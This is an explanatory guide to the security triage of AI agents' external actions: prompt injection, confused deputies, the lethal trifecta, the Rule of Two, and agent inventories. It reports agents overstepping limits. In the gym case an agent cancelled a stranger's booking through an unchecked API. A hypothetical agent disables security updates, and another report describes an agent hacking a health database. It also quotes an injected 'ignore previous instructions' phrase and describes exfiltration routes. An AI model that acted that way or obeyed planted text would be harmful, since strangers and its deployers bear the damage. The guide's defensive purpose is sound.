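# Risk triage for AI agents that act outside an organisation

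## What external actions by AI agents are and what triaging them means

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling tools. A model without tools can only produce text, but tools let it search a mailbox, update a customer record, fill in a web form or pay an invoice, often with nobody watching. An external action is a step that sends data to a person or system outside the organisation that runs the agent, or that changes something in an outside system. Other steps stay inside the organisation.

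Triage means sorting agents and their actions by risk, quickly and consistently, to decide how much review and control each one gets. Organisations need it because they cannot review everything. Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows is impractical at scale, and warns that people who must approve a constant stream of requests stop reading them properly.

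### The agent loop

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find out whether a hotel has a room for forty people on 12 March and to tell the speaker. The agent does this in a loop.

1. The software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the employee's request.
2. The model reads the context and produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its details. Here it asks for the hotel's web page.
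3. The software executes the call and fetches the page.
4. The software adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The model now has the hotel's page in front of it and proposes the next call, an email to the speaker.

An agent calls tools in a loop until the model gives an answer instead of another call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

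Most controls on an agent depend on the gap between steps 2 and 3. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". A proposed email is only text until software acts on it, so a rule or a person can still stop it. However, the organisation does not always control this gap. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the model may search several times before the customer's software receives anything. A security team can switch such a tool on or off, but its own software cannot inspect each search before it runs.

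Step 4 is where the trouble starts. The hotel's page, which a stranger wrote, now sits in the same context as the employee's request.

### Kinds of external action

Most of what agents do outside the organisation falls into seven kinds of action. Two involve an API, an interface through which one program makes requests of another.

| Kind | Example | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Message to a person | Emailing the speaker to confirm the date | Text in the organisation's name |
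| File or data sharing | Giving an outside designer access to a folder | Documents, for as long as the access lasts |
| API call that reads | Asking a courier's system where a parcel is | The query |
| API call that changes something | Moving the delivery to another day | A change in someone else's records |
| Web request | Opening the hotel's page | The address, with anything the agent wrote into it |
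| Purchase | Paying the deposit | Money and a commitment |
| Request to another organisation's agent | Asking the hotel's booking agent for a price | Whatever the request contains |

The actions in the two rows that only fetch information can leak secrets, although they look safe and reviewers tend to approve them with little scrutiny. IMDA treats read-only access as the lighter case because an agent that can only read a database cannot damage it. But Google's *Focus on Agents* lists opening a website among the ways an agent can leak information, since the agent can write private data into the address it requests and the site's owner will receive it. Reading also brings text written by strangers into the agent's context.

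Sorting by kind of action is better than sorting by tool. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) argue for this in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* because several search products do the same job, while a single connector (a component that gives an agent access to a service) may let the agent both read a code repository and change it. Approving "the GitHub connector" therefore leaves it unclear which of these actions is approved. The extreme case is a computer-use agent, which operates a screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would and can perform every action in the table with that one tool.

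Khoo and colleagues also separate ordinary conversation from official communication, meaning messages that formally represent the organisation to customers, regulators, courts or the press. The distinction is worth keeping within the first row because a wrong statement sent to a regulator may be a legal problem, whereas a wrong date sent to a speaker is a nuisance.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which an agent follows instructions planted in text it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model does so. The candidate had no access to the system and only had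 to write something it would read.

Developers have largely fixed a similar flaw in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The fix is to send the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database can never treat the contents as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

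Developers try to restore the boundary with labels that mark whether text came from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train the model to take orders from only the first two. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the labels work. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. Then they took a conversation about gardening and labelled all of it as user text. In the parts written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the style overrode the label, and the classifiers gave an average probability of 85% to reasoning and 2% to user text.

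The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The gardening test used one small open model, and the paper's attacks were run against models from 2025, so the percentages will be more out of date than the explanation.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, attacks carried over from a similar contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against some Gemini and Claude models. But when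 the Google DeepMind team replaced the human attackers with a swarm of AI agents that shared notes on what had worked, the swarm reliably succeeded against models that had looked robust, and more capable attacking models succeeded more often.

The test conditions limit what that result shows about real attacks. The team switched off the protections that surround Gemini in normal use, and the contestants could see the whole conversation, which a real outsider usually cannot. Their goals were also harmless. In one scenario, they had to trick an agent that was booking a tutoring session into logging someone's vital signs. A model might refuse an openly malicious request but follow a pointless one. Even so, a low success rate offers little reassurance, because emails cost nothing to send. At 0.5%, two hundred attempts yield one success on average. It is sensible for triage to assume that some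 injections will succeed.

What the attacker gains then depends on what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes two terms from conventional security engineering. An attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The source is untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that an attacker could plausibly write or alter. The sink is very often an external action. Screening rules based on an agent's capabilities start from this pairing.

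### Three causes of harm

An attacker is only one of the ways in which an external action goes wrong.

The second is a mistake that nobody planned or gains from. Google gives the example of an agent that shares private data by emailing the wrong "Mike".

In the third case, the agent carries out its task competently but in a way nobody intended. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC), the joint guidance of the Five Eyes cyber agencies, gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they force restarts. Clinton (2026) describes a real and more benign case in *Zero risk isn't the job*. An agent helping to manage an outage at Anthropic found the root cause and, with no human yet present, asked another agent to write the fix.

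Google groups mistakes and unintended pursuit together as accidental. Khoo and colleagues do much the same under "agent failure", but add a separate category for tools that break. For triage, a broken tool can count as a mistake. Mistakes and unintended pursuit are worth keeping separate, because testing an agent for accuracy will catch errors such as choosing the wrong Mike but may well miss the uptime agent, which does exactly what its target rewards.

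The distinction also matters for agents that read no untrusted content. Clinton advises that their agent-specific risk is near zero and that reviewers should move quickly. This is about right for attackers but understates the risk from the other two causes. For example, the outage agent read no untrusted content, by Clinton's own assessment.

### Baseline risk, residual risk and risk tiers

IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact: how probable the harm is, and how bad. A triage estimates it twice.

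Baseline risk is the risk an action carries because of its kind, before counting deployment-specific controls. Risk managers usually call this "inherent risk". *Inherent Risk*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as the risk when management has taken no direct action to alter its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after counting the deployment-specific controls, and NIST's *residual risk* entry defines it in nearly the same words.

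Email to outsiders has a fairly high baseline risk because the agent cannot recall a message that someone has read, whereas it can reschedule a meeting. If the agent can write only to speakers whose addresses are already on file, it can no longer email the budget to a stranger. It could still send the budget to a speaker by attaching the wrong document, and that is part of the residual risk. Working out the rest takes judgement. Khoo and colleagues point out that filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones, and that two capabilities can together create a risk that neither creates alone.

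"Baseline" has a second meaning in this field. In GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework*, baseline risks are those that every agent is assumed to have, whatever it can do. A typical entry in GovTech Singapore's *Baseline Risks* is that models with poor safety tuning are more susceptible to prompt injection. This baseline is the same for an agent that reads parcel data and one that pays invoices. From here on, baseline risk means the risk of a particular action before controls, which differs a great deal between those two agents.

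A risk tier is a level that a reviewer assigns to an action or agent to set its default treatment. The automation firm Dayos, one of the companies in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests went into the lowest tier, which the agent handles by itself. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. The scheme is clear and easy to apply, but password resets are an odd fit for the lowest tier because, although anyone can reverse a reset, it may be harder to undo what an impostor did with the account in the meantime.

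### The possible outcomes

A triage gives each external action one of four outcomes.

*Allow* means that the software executes the call without a prior check, although it should still keep a record.

*Allow with limits* means the call runs only within bounds set in advance, such as a list of recipients or a spending cap. Clinton suggests a stricter limit for an email agent that also reads web results, allowing it to write drafts but never send them. This technically turns an external action into an internal one, because the draft stays in the organisation's own mailbox.

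*Require approval* means that a person must agree before the call runs. Stanford University asks for this before actions such as external communications, publishing, spending and deletions. ChatGPT's check covers a narrower set of actions. According to OpenAI, when ChatGPT detects that a request would pass something from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

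*Refuse* means not giving the agent the ability at all. Sometimes the refusal extends to the whole project. David C writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

Triage assigns an outcome to each action, so one agent will usually have several outcomes. The agent that looks for a hotel room might open web pages freely, email only the speakers on file, pay a deposit only after an organiser has approved the amount, and be unable to share a folder with anyone.

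## How agents differ from conventional software integrations in a security review

A software integration is a standing connection between two systems. A company might run a nightly script that copies the day's approved invoices into an external accounting service. Security teams had an established way of reviewing such connections long before agents existed, and a team will probably review its first agent the same way.

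NIST's catalogue of security controls contains the core of that review. Its control on information exchange, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-3*, requires an organisation to approve each exchange under an agreement and to review that agreement at an interval it chooses. The organisation must also document the interface, the security requirements and each side's responsibilities. A separate NIST guide covers planning, establishing, maintaining and discontinuing a connection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Data Exchange Security Guide*.

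### What a conventional review assumes

A reviewer of the invoice script will usually want a data-flow diagram, a list of endpoints, the script's permissions, a completed vendor questionnaire, a contract and a date for the next review. Each rests on an assumption, and some of those assumptions fail when an agent replaces the script.

A data-flow diagram shows which data moves from which system to which, so whoever draws it must know the paths in advance. The script has one path, so its diagram is complete. An agent, by contrast, might be able to read a mailbox, a contracts folder and the invoices, and both write to the accounting service and send email. A reviewer can draw all six routes from what the agent reads to where it writes, but the model chooses among them on every run. The diagram then shows what could happen, which is useful but is not what the form was designed to record.

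Endpoints are the network addresses at which a service accepts requests. A security review that lists the endpoints a program contacts assumes that they are all in its code. That assumption holds for an agent if each of its tools has a fixed address built in, but not if the agent has a browser or another tool that fetches whatever address the model supplies.

Permissions usually take the form of OAuth scopes. OAuth is a standard way of giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program gets a token, a string of characters that it sends with every request, and the token carries scopes such as "read invoices". The service enforces these scopes on agents and scripts alike. Reviewers tolerate unneeded permissions in a script because its code never uses them, but an agent may use any permission it holds. Agents also tend to start with too many permissions.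 RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, notes that developers often give them broad keys because that is the fastest way to get a demonstration working.

A vendor questionnaire covers topics such as how a supplier encrypts data, vets its staff and tests its software. It is based on the assumption that the risk lies mostly in how well the supplier runs its business. That still matters with an agent, which may have several suppliers, such as one for the model and another for the connector. But even if they all give good answers, the reviewer learns little about what the agent will do when it reads a hostile web page.

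Assigning responsibility by contract assumes that anyone who can cause a loss has signed the contract or works for someone who has. The accounting firm has signed, but the stranger who wrote the web page has not, and neither has any outsider the agent might harm.

Periodic re-review relies on the system staying much the same between reviews, or on someone announcing a change. This is reasonable for a script, whose behaviour changes mainly when a developer edits it. An agent's behaviour can change without any edit to the company's own code. Anthropic's outage agent, for instance, behaved differently after a model upgrade. An agent's permissions can also become outdated. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that checks its authorisation once, at start-up, and then relies on the stored result. When an attacker compromises a scheduling component that the agent uses, the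 old approval still gives access to sensitive account functions.

### The same token, used by a script and by an agent

Suppose the invoice script's token lets its holder create, change and delete invoices and edit suppliers' bank details, but the script only creates invoices. The company then gives the same token to an agent and asks it to sort out invoices that do not match their orders.

| | Nightly invoice script | Agent with the same token |
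|---|---|---|
| Calls | Creates each approved invoice, in an order a developer wrote | Any call the token permits, in an order the model chooses |
| Permission to edit bank details | Lies idle | Available on every run |
| Invoice with the note "our bank details have changed, please update them" | Copies the note as text | May edit the bank details |
| What can change its behaviour | Mainly new code | New code, a new model, reworded instructions, another tool, or the text it reads |
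| Whose authority it uses | Its own account's | Its own account's, or that of the employee who set the task |
| Same input twice | Same calls | Possibly different calls |
| A call fails | Records an error and stops | May look for another way |

The note about bank details may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, and a conscientious clerk would ring the supplier before updating the record. The company wants the agent because it can act on notes like this one, but that ability also makes it vulnerable. The script cannot help with a mismatched invoice, though nobody can fool it with a note.

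Variable behaviour also means that agents need more testing. ASD's ACSC attributes the variation to chance in how the model generates text, differences in the rest of the context, and changes in the agent's surroundings. The guidance gives no measurements, but an ordinary acceptance test can easily miss a low error rate. If an agent mishandles one run in a hundred, at random, it has about an 82% chance of getting through twenty test runs without a fault. A tester would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. With the script, one successful run on a typical invoice is decent evidence that the next will succeed.

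The same variation makes incidents harder to investigate, because giving the agent the same input again may not reproduce the fault. RK points out that many teams do not log an agent's intermediate decisions in enough detail to show what it did and why.

### The confused deputy

The question of whose authority a program uses is much older than language models. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses to do what they could not do themselves. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Its compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, could write in its own directory to record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The user had no right to write there, but the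 compiler did, so the operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler acting with authority from two parties and being unable to keep the two apart. Case-by-case fixes looked unpromising, because refusing every file in that directory would block legitimate requests, while refusing only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed.

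In the Five Eyes guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe a modern version, a hypothetical agent that manages procurement.

1. The organisation wants to reduce friction, so it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It checks these permissions only once, at deployment.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and to trust its actions.
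3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow.
4. Through carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments.
5. The logs record these as actions by a trusted agent, which delays detection.

The attacker never breaks into the financial system. The low-risk rating may have been right for the tool by itself, since the tool had no access to payments, but it was a mistake to rate the tool separately from the agent that would read its output.

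Hardy's remedy was for the user to pass the compiler a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it, instead of a bare file name. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for it to pass. This works because the compiler can tell which permission belongs to which file. A language model has no comparable way to tell apart the parties it acts for, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable" deputy and treats the danger as one that can be reduced and contained but not removed.

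One way to contain it is delegated identity, where the agent acts with the rights of whoever makes the request instead of using a powerful account of its own. In another of the Five Eyes scenarios, a malicious insider outside the IT team asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. It could not have done so with only the insider's rights.

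Limiting an agent to its user's rights does not help when a finance manager asks it to summarise a supplier's email that contains planted instructions, because the agent then has the finance manager's rights. David C endorses a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While reading the supplier's email, the agent could do only what the supplier could do. The rule is sound, but taken literally, it would stop an agent from filing an outside email in the company's own records.

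### The Salesloft Drift theft

An incident can involve an AI product but have little to do with AI. Drift is an AI chatbot owned by Salesloft, a sales-software company. Businesses typically connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

An investigation commissioned by Salesloft found that a hacker had access to the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, from March to June 2025 (The Record, *Salesloft*). The hacker also got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from at least 8 to 18 August, the hacker used the tokens to query businesses' Salesforce systems directly and export large volumes of data, then searched the data for passwords and keys that might open further systems.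 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the hacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read mail in a very small number of accounts.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, whereas Salesforce said a "small number of customers" were affected. Both may be true, since Salesforce has so many customers. Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks were among the organisations that confirmed they were affected. All three sell security products and presumably review their vendors carefully.

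The chatbot's model plays no part in these accounts, and the theft would have worked just as well if Drift had been an ordinary contact form. The failure was in a conventional integration, where a supplier stored tokens that gave access to a great deal of data and worked for whoever held them. This part of the problem is old and has long-standing remedies, such as narrower scopes, tokens that expire quickly and a fast way to revoke them. An agent with a stored token has the same weakness, however well its model resists prompt injection.

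### The gym booking

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an agent had harmed a stranger even though no attack had taken place. A man named Andrew had told an agent called OpenClaw to book gym classes, and it found a way to book them much earlier than the gym allowed. The ABC report, as quoted in Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), says several weeks ahead, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says months beyond the normal limit.

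Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent discovered that the gym's API did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, then told Andrew that he had moved up to third.

Andrew asked the agent to put the stranger back, but it could not. According to PhoneArena, the commands for making a reservation and joining the waiting list both had a permission check, and only the command for cancelling lacked one.

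These accounts all rely on a single piece of journalism, ABC's report. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which includes the ACSC, took it seriously enough to publish a notice the next day. It classed the incident as specification gaming, meeting an objective through an unintended loophole, as the uptime agent did. However, Andrew's agent did its damage in somebody else's system.

A conventional review would probably have missed the danger, because the reviewer would have checked what Andrew's account was supposed to be able to do and trusted the gym's API to enforce it. With a script, such trust usually does no harm even when it is misplaced, because no honest developer would write a step that cancels a stranger's booking. An agent may try that step simply because it might work. An organisation therefore cannot let its agent do whatever an outside system permits.

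More serious cases followed the gym incident. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research.

### The argument that agents only inherit existing risk

Some security writers think that little of this is new. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. RK thinks the workflow around the model is more likely to be a weak point than the model itself, and advises companies to treat an agent like any other new service that can write to real systems. Shafiabady, an expert quoted in Information Age, said of the gym case that AI did not create the flaw but "simply found it faster than a human ever would".

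The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and face many of the same threats. Most of the prerequisites they list for deploying an agent would suit any sensitive software: least privilege (granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as it needs it), credentials that expire when the job is complete, checks on third-party components, and an incident plan that staff have rehearsed.

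RK observes that questions about AI security tend to go to machine-learning teams, who can evaluate a model but do not run access control. The engineers who have spent decades securing connections between services often hear about an agent only once it is live. A separate review process for AI could easily make this worse.

The argument is right about how much damage an agent can do, because that depends mostly on its access. It is weaker on how likely the damage is. A missing permission check is an old kind of flaw, but few people would have probed a gym's software for one to get into a fitness class. If every customer's agent may do so routinely, the same flaw is riskier.

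RK also goes too far in claiming that all the problems would persist with a better model. That is true of excessive permissions but only partly true of prompt injection, which RK includes, since some models resist it much better than others. The Five Eyes agencies themselves say that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems, and that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. It therefore makes sense to keep the existing review process but change the form.

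### What to keep, change and add

The vendor questionnaire, the contract and the checks on stored credentials can stay nearly as they are. The main change is that the vendors now include the model's developer and the makers of connectors. The Drift theft is a good reason not to neglect these parts of the review in favour of newer questions.

Other parts of the review need changing. A reviewer should treat every permission in a token as one the agent will eventually use. For the invoice agent, this means either getting a token that cannot edit bank details or accepting that the agent may edit them. The data-flow diagram has to show everything the agent could read and everywhere it could write. Acceptance tests need to run the same task many times. The yearly review can stay, but a new model, a new tool or rewritten instructions should also trigger a review.

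Security reviews designed for conventional integrations omit some questions that did not arise with scripts. One is who can write the text that the agent reads. For the invoice agent, that is every supplier and anyone who can pass for one. Another is whose rights the agent uses when it acts on that text. A third is what the agent could do to outsiders that the other system would wrongly permit.

The last missing question is what the agent does when something blocks it. The invoice script stops. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents, by default, also halt and refer uncertain cases to a person. A reviewer can test this before approval by making a copy of the system, removing a permission the agent needs, running the task a few dozen times, and checking whether the agent reports the problem or looks for a way round it.

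## The first pass: listing what an agent can reach and screening the combination

The first pass begins with a search for agents, because a triage covers only those that somebody knows about. The reviewer then records what each agent can read and send, and applies a screening rule to the combination. The first pass should be quick, because the aim is only to decide which agents need a longer look.

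### Finding the agents

Agents that arrive through purchasing or an IT project are easy to list. But employees can also set them up without telling anyone, by connecting an assistant to a work mailbox in a few clicks or writing a short script that calls a model in a loop. Clinton assumes this has already happened in every organisation, and warns that refusing requests makes the problem worse, because employees go ahead anyway and the security team has no records and usually no way to turn the agent off.

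*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. Those figures include ordinary chatbots, so a security vendor's count, also cited in the paper, is more relevant to agents. The vendor examined nearly 10,000 developers' environments and found that about half of the developers had installed at least one MCP server, a connector built to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard.

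No single kind of evidence reveals every agent. Network logs show a connection to a model provider but not which program opened it, and they show nothing if the model runs locally. A software inventory lists installed products, so it misses scripts. Canale and Soulis compared two agents on the same Windows machine. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left six kinds of trace, including an installation record and configuration folders. A home-made script that behaved the same way left only two, a connection to the model and a command window.

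Searching for agent-like behaviour does not solve this. Canale and Soulis tested two rules that flag programs which hold an internet connection and also run commands. Both flagged every ordinary program the researchers had built to behave like an agent while talking to a non-AI service. Their own detector, which also checks whether the service at the other end is a model provider, flagged none of these programs and found every test agent in most runs.

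The trial used 12 artificial agents on one workstation, so it is a poor guide to detection rates in a real company. It did show a problem with timing, as a single scan caught an intermittent agent only about one time in three. If the scans are independent, eight of them would catch such an agent about 96% of the time. Scans will usually miss an agent that runs once for a few seconds.

Agents hosted in the cloud leave no trace on the laptop, so a better place to look for them is the list of outside applications that employees have authorised to use their work accounts. Administrators of mail and document systems can usually see this list. Asking staff is also worthwhile, with a promise not to punish anyone. Some will keep quiet, but those who answer can explain what the agent is for, which a scan would not reveal.

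ASD's ACSC recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents, comparing it periodically with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent that is not in it. Denying access is sound once the registry is nearly complete. Before then, cutting off every unlisted agent would interrupt real work and lead people to hide their agents better. It seems wiser to set a short deadline for registration and immediately stop only the unlisted agents that handle sensitive data.

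### The action register

The register needs one entry per agent. The example below is the agent that looks for a hotel room, before anyone has limited it.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person who answers for the agent | The events manager |
| Identity | The account it uses, and whose rights that account carries | The events manager's own account |
| Inputs | Everything it reads, and who could write each item | Hotel websites and incoming mail (anyone), the speaker list (staff) |
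| Data | Everything it could read, needed or not | The whole mailbox, speakers' addresses, the event budget |
| Tools | What each tool can actually do | A browser, a payment tool, and a mail connector that reads, sends and deletes |
| Outward channels | Every route by which data or a change can leave | Email to any address, web requests, hotel booking forms, payments |
| Suppliers | Who runs the model and each connector | The model's developer, the mail provider, the payment firm |
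| Records | Where its actions are logged | The mail system's log only |

Each entry has one line beneath it for every external action. The line lists the kind of action, the possible recipients, the data the action could carry and whether anyone can undo it, with space for a risk tier and an outcome. For an email to a speaker, the line would record that the connector can send to any address, that the message could carry anything in the mailbox, and that nobody can recall it.

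Some of these fields are harder to fill in than they look. For identity, Clinton describes two clear cases: an agent with its own single-purpose account, and an agent that an employee operates at the keyboard and answers for. Accountability is less clear when an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person is not watching. Delegated identity limits what an agent can do, but this ambiguity is a real drawback. It applies to the hotel agent if it runs overnight.

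Reviewers need to sort the agent's inputs by who could have written them. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) does this for an email assistant, treating contacts and drafts as trusted, and received mail and attachments as untrusted. This is a reasonable start, but a draft reply often quotes the message it answers. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) makes the general point that a trusted system may contain text from untrusted people. For instance, a company's own customer database contains whatever customers typed into the complaint form. Clinton suggests writing down once what counts as untrusted, so that reviewers don't have to argue about it at every review.

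A tool connector's label is weak evidence of what it can do. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) reports a scan of 4,806 MCP servers in which 787, about 16%, appeared able to reach files although their category did not suggest it. Many had a legitimate reason, such as saving their own notes, so 787 is not a count of dangerous connectors. But because a category can leave out file access, the register should record what a connector can reach instead of what its catalogue entry says.

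The supplier field can go out of date within days. *Exposed by Design* (2026) repeated a survey of MCP servers on the public internet after about 72 hours and found that 41.6% of them had disappeared. Many of these were probably hobby projects, and a large firm's connectors should last longer. But an employee's home-made agent may well depend on a hobby project.

### Outward channels that reviewers miss

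Reviewers usually remember email and payments, but a tool can also pass data out in several ways that do not look like sending anything. Willison (2025) calls the possible routes "almost limitless" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

An agent can leak private data by putting it in a web address, so Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests restricting the agent to addresses that a trusted source has returned. Search queries can leak data in the same way, even without an attacker. If an agent searches for "venues for announcing the merger with Acme", the search company receives news of the merger.

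An agent can leak data through an image in its answer. Many chat windows load images automatically, so if the image's address contains private data, the user's device requests that address and the site's owner receives the data. This is easy to overlook, and a check on tool calls will not catch it, because the agent makes no tool call. A link in the answer has the same effect if the user clicks on it.

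Shared documents and tickets are outward channels whenever outsiders can read them. An agent that comments on a file shared with an outside designer has in effect sent the designer a message. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) searched 1,360 MCP servers for tools that could send data out. Such tools were most common in email and messaging connectors, at 37%. Project-management connectors came second, at 15%, though few people think of a task list as a way to send data out.

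Logs can also carry data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can stream a record of each tool call to a logging system the customer chooses. Clinton notes that the stream includes prompt text by default, so if another company hosts the logging system, that company receives the prompts too.

The model may also be outside the organisation. Every time the agent calls a hosted model, it sends the whole context to whoever runs that model. A contract normally covers this for approved agents, but Canale and Soulis observe that home-made agents often reach a model through a reseller, which the organisation may not have vetted.

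An agent with no outward tools may still be able to ask another agent that has them to act on its behalf. For each agent, the register should therefore list the other agents it can message and count their channels as its own. Where the other agent belongs to someone else, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to define who is accountable for the data that passes in each direction.

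### The lethal trifecta

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term capability chaining for risks that arise only when tools are combined. For example, an agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends email could transfer data out of an organisation without authorisation (exfiltration).

The lethal trifecta is a rule for spotting such combinations. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", published it in June 2025. An agent is open to data theft if it has all three of the following:

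- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

Willison gives the example of an email that asks someone's AI assistant to forward the owner's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. The email is the untrusted content, the mailbox holds the private data, and forwarding sends that data out. If any one of these is missing, the theft fails, because the attacker can't instruct the assistant, has nothing to steal, or can't receive the stolen messages.

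The three abilities can come from different products. Zhao and colleagues found that 370 of the 1,360 servers had at least one tool with one of the three abilities, but only two servers had all three. They then assembled ten sets of popular tools, nine of which combined tools from several servers, and ran them in a coding agent that acted without asking for approval. In nine of the ten sets, a planted instruction caused the agent to leak private data at least once in ten attempts. The outcome also depends on the model, since every attempt failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a further test of seven models.

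A company that approves connectors one at a time would probably have passed nearly all of these servers. Willison points out that vendors have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route the data took out, but they cannot do this for a customer who combines tools from several vendors.

### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta is about theft only. An attacker might instead want the agent to delete files or make a payment, which requires no data to leave. Meta's rule, published on 31 October 2025, widens the third element to include this. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

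- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as a file, a booking or a setting. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run autonomously. In that case, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

The rule was modelled on the trifecta and on a guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Programmers following this 2019 guideline pick at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

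Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that reads new mail, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. A spam message tells it to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. Meta offers three ways to prevent this:

- Keep B and C but drop A. The bot processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so it never reads the spam.
- Keep A and C but drop B. The bot has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment.
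- Keep A and B but restrict C. The bot sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

The last design shows that applying "two out of three" takes judgement. Meta counts C as removed even though the bot can still send email, because it can send only to trusted recipients. That stops the theft, but Meta also mentions that an attacker might use the bot to send phishing messages to its owner's friends, who are presumably trusted recipients. Trusting certain senders creates a similar problem, since a friend can forward a hostile email or lose control of an account.

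#### Switching during a session

The limit applies to a session, so an agent can have different properties at different times. Meta gives the example of an agent that starts with A and C to browse the web, then loses its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The agent can't safely switch back, because by then its context may contain a planted instruction as well as private data, and restoring communication would give the attacker a way to extract that data. To go back online, the agent needs a new session with an empty context.

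A new session is a clean start only if the agent's memory is clean too. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that an instruction saved to an agent's memory loads again in the next session. A commentary that shares the title of Meta's post, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raises the question of whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. For triage, it is safer to assume that it does, at least where the memory lasts between sessions.

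#### Willison's objection

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule but objected to that label for A and C, because an agent that reads untrusted content (A) and can change things (C) may do harm without access to private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, private or not, so an agent without B can write to and communicate with only systems that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

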